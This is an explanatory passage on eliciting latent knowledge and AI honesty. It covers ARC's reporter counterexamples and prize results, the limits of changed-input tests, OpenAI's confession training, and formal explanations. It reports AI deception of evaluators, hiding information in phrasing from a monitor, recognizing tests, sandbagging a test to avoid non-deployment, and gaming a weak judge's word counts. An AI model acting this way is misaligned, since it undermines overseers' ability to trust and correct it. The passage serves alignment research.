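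Timing offers another way to tell the reporters apart. The simulator needs the finished video, while the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed what happens to the diamond. Training could therefore penalize reporters that use later steps in the predictor's calculation. This approach fails if a robber installs a perfect fake image before deciding whether to steal the diamond. What people will believe is then determined before the diamond's fate, so a reporter that answers early will give the human belief.

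The simulator also works with any predictor that produces a video, while a translator works with only one. Training could therefore penalize reporters that work with many predictors. A simulator could escape this penalty by checking whether it is connected to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it isn't.

The last penalty in the report by Christiano and colleagues is for inconsistent answers, which resembles the approach of Pres and colleagues. Suppose two plans are almost identical, but the theft is visible in one and hidden in the other. A reporter that announces a theft only in the first plan looks suspicious. A bad reporter could learn to tell a false story that stays consistent across many plans, but this might take more computation than telling the truth, a question Christiano and colleagues leave open.

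#### The prize contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited outside proposals. It received 197 and paid out $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. A proposal could win a prize by defeating every counterexample already published. The organizers then described new counterexamples to the main groups of winning proposals.

In one proposal's example, a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so the video doesn't show it going up. A translator reports a theft every time, while a simulator stops reporting one on the tenth attempt. Training could penalize a reporter for changing its answer when the predictor's activations have hardly changed. But a predictor might store facts in something like sentences, where inserting "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning. A truthful reporter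 would then also have to change its answer in response to a small change in activations.

The most popular winning idea was to reward a reporter when its answers help another AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. The reporter could cheat by hiding information in its choice of words or in its answers to questions that nobody can check. The same objection applies to rewarding simulatability. A model could learn phrasings that reveal its next answer to the model trying to predict it, but that mean something else to people. Such a code is less likely if the two models are trained separately.

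None of these counterexamples proves that the problem is unsolvable. In 2021, Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a method exists for even the worst case.

### The limits of changed inputs

Rerunning a model with a changed input avoids the problem of unreliable labels, but someone has to choose what to change. In a hint test the choice is obvious, because the researchers planted the hint. A decision that rests on 100 yes-or-no features allows 100 single changes, 4,950 changes of two features and 161,700 changes of three. The combinations matter when a model has more than one reason that would be enough to produce its answer. If a professor's opinion and a leaked answer key both point to A, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged. Each hint would then appear to have no effect when tested separately, although removing both would change the answer.

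A very capable system may also rely on a pattern that people have no name for and would not think to remove. People could ask the system to suggest changes, but then it would influence which tests it faces.

Random changes reduce this dependence but easily miss rare causes. If one in 100 possible changes would expose a problem, the chance that 300 random ones all miss it is about 5%. If only one in a million would, getting the chance down to 5% takes about 3 million runs. That many runs may be practical for a short answer, but not for a task that takes a model several hours.

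Long tasks in the real world are also hard to rerun. Suppose a system manages a company for a year and makes 1,000 decisions, each in response to what customers and competitors have done since the last one. Engineers can rerun the tenth decision with a changed input. But if the decision changes, the next 990 would have had different inputs, which nobody recorded. Engineers can simulate those inputs, but the result is then only as accurate as the simulation.

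Finally, a model may recognize a test and behave differently because of it. NLA descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized tests. An altered input can look artificial, and the model's response then shows how it behaves when tested. Repeating the test doesn't correct this error, because every run has the same flaw.

### Training a model to confess

Another approach is to ask the model where it fell short and reward it only for telling the truth. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes such an experiment with GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model. After its normal answer, the model writes a "confession" that lists the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any doubts or difficult judgments. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. That score never affects the reward for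 the main answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for admitting it.

OpenAI tested the model in situations designed to provoke misconduct, such as cheating or inventing facts. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. From OpenAI's definition, this appears to be a share of all cases, not just those in which the model broke its instructions. The share of violations left unconfessed would then be 22% if the model broke its instructions in 20% of cases, but about 7% if it did so in 60%. Most failures to confess came from confusion, for instance because the instructions were unclear or the model had not noticed its mistake.

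The judge of a confession doesn't have to be as capable as the model. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that an admission is usually easier to verify than an answer, because it tells the judge where to look. Honesty earns more on average if

$$P(\text{judge accepts a true admission}) > P(\text{judge accepts a false denial})$$

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests. Cheating then earns more reward on average for the main answer. Suppose also that falsely denying the cheating would fool the confession judge 50% of the time, while admitting it and pointing to the line where it happened would convince the judge 90% of the time. Admitting it then earns more reward on average for the confession.

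One experiment used a deliberately weak judge to reward both the model's answers and its confessions. The model had to write sentences with exact numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, and the judge often accepted the false count. As training went on, the judge became worse at noticing wrong word counts in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until they reported nearly all of the model's failures.

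This is encouraging for a checker who is less capable than the model, but the judge could verify a wrong word count once the model pointed it out. In the vault example, people might be unable to confirm either an admission or a denial. If they accept both equally often, the reward does not favor honesty. Training could then produce something like the human simulator, which confesses only to what the judge would believe.

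It is also unclear how much the training improved the model's honesty. In a follow-up with a newer version, Barak and colleagues found little change in cases where the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, it more often said plainly that it had failed to follow an instruction, where previously it had said it was unsure. But the model had shown no deliberate omissions before training either, so it may have learned to write more thorough reports rather than more honest ones. On one test, the results even seemed to get worse. The model found out that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%, and sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. After training, it often admitted that the answers were wrong but didn't say why it had given them.

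Confessions were often less useful than the chain of thought for helping a monitor tell whether a hint had influenced an answer. Barak and colleagues also point out that the confessions' rigid format may leave out problems nobody has thought to ask about.

Asking about a specific problem can produce a false confession. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B about four traits it had not been trained to show, including inventing citations and promoting itself. It confessed to them on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) studied 14 models with planted hidden quirks and found that how often they confessed depended greatly on the question. A comparison model without a planted quirk also gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession. The details of that confession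 came largely from the question, so they were no more reliable than the invented names and quotations in NLA descriptions.

### Explanations that only a machine reads

An explanation doesn't need a human reader if a program can check it and act on the result. The Alignment Research Center hopes to use such explanations to elicit latent knowledge. They would be formal arguments about a network's calculations and could be as large as the network itself. The limits on human reading and memory that Yampolskiy describes would no longer matter, but checking the argument would still have to be computationally feasible.

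A strict proof of how a large network behaves on all its inputs is usually out of reach. The center therefore wants to formalize a weaker kind of argument, which gives an estimate that later arguments can revise. It starts from what the center calls the presumption of independence. If nothing is known about how two quantities $X$ and $Y$ are related, the default estimate for the average of their product is

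$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

An argument can then improve the estimate by pointing out a connection between them.

Suppose the vault has two cameras. According to the predictor, each shows the diamond in 90% of ordinary cases, and both show it at once in 90%. If the two were unrelated, both would show it in only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. A good explanation accounts for the extra 9 points by tracing both images back to the same place in the predictor's calculations. People might recognize that place as the diamond's location, but the explanation doesn't require them to.

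Now the system proposes a plan that sends the same fake picture to both cameras. The predictor again forecasts a diamond on both, but this time the agreement has a different source inside the network. A program that has the explanation for ordinary cases could detect that the explanation doesn't cover this one and reject the plan, without needing a reporter or a person who understands the trick.

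The center's paper on the presumption of independence mainly states the problem. It lists properties a method for such estimates should have, and leaves open whether any method can accept sound arguments while rejecting spurious ones. A working method would also need a set of ordinary cases that people trust, since an explanation based on cases with hidden tampering would treat tampering as normal. It would also raise false alarms. For example, a mirror that showed both cameras the real diamond might make their images agree for a new reason, and people would still have to find out whether the diamond was safe.
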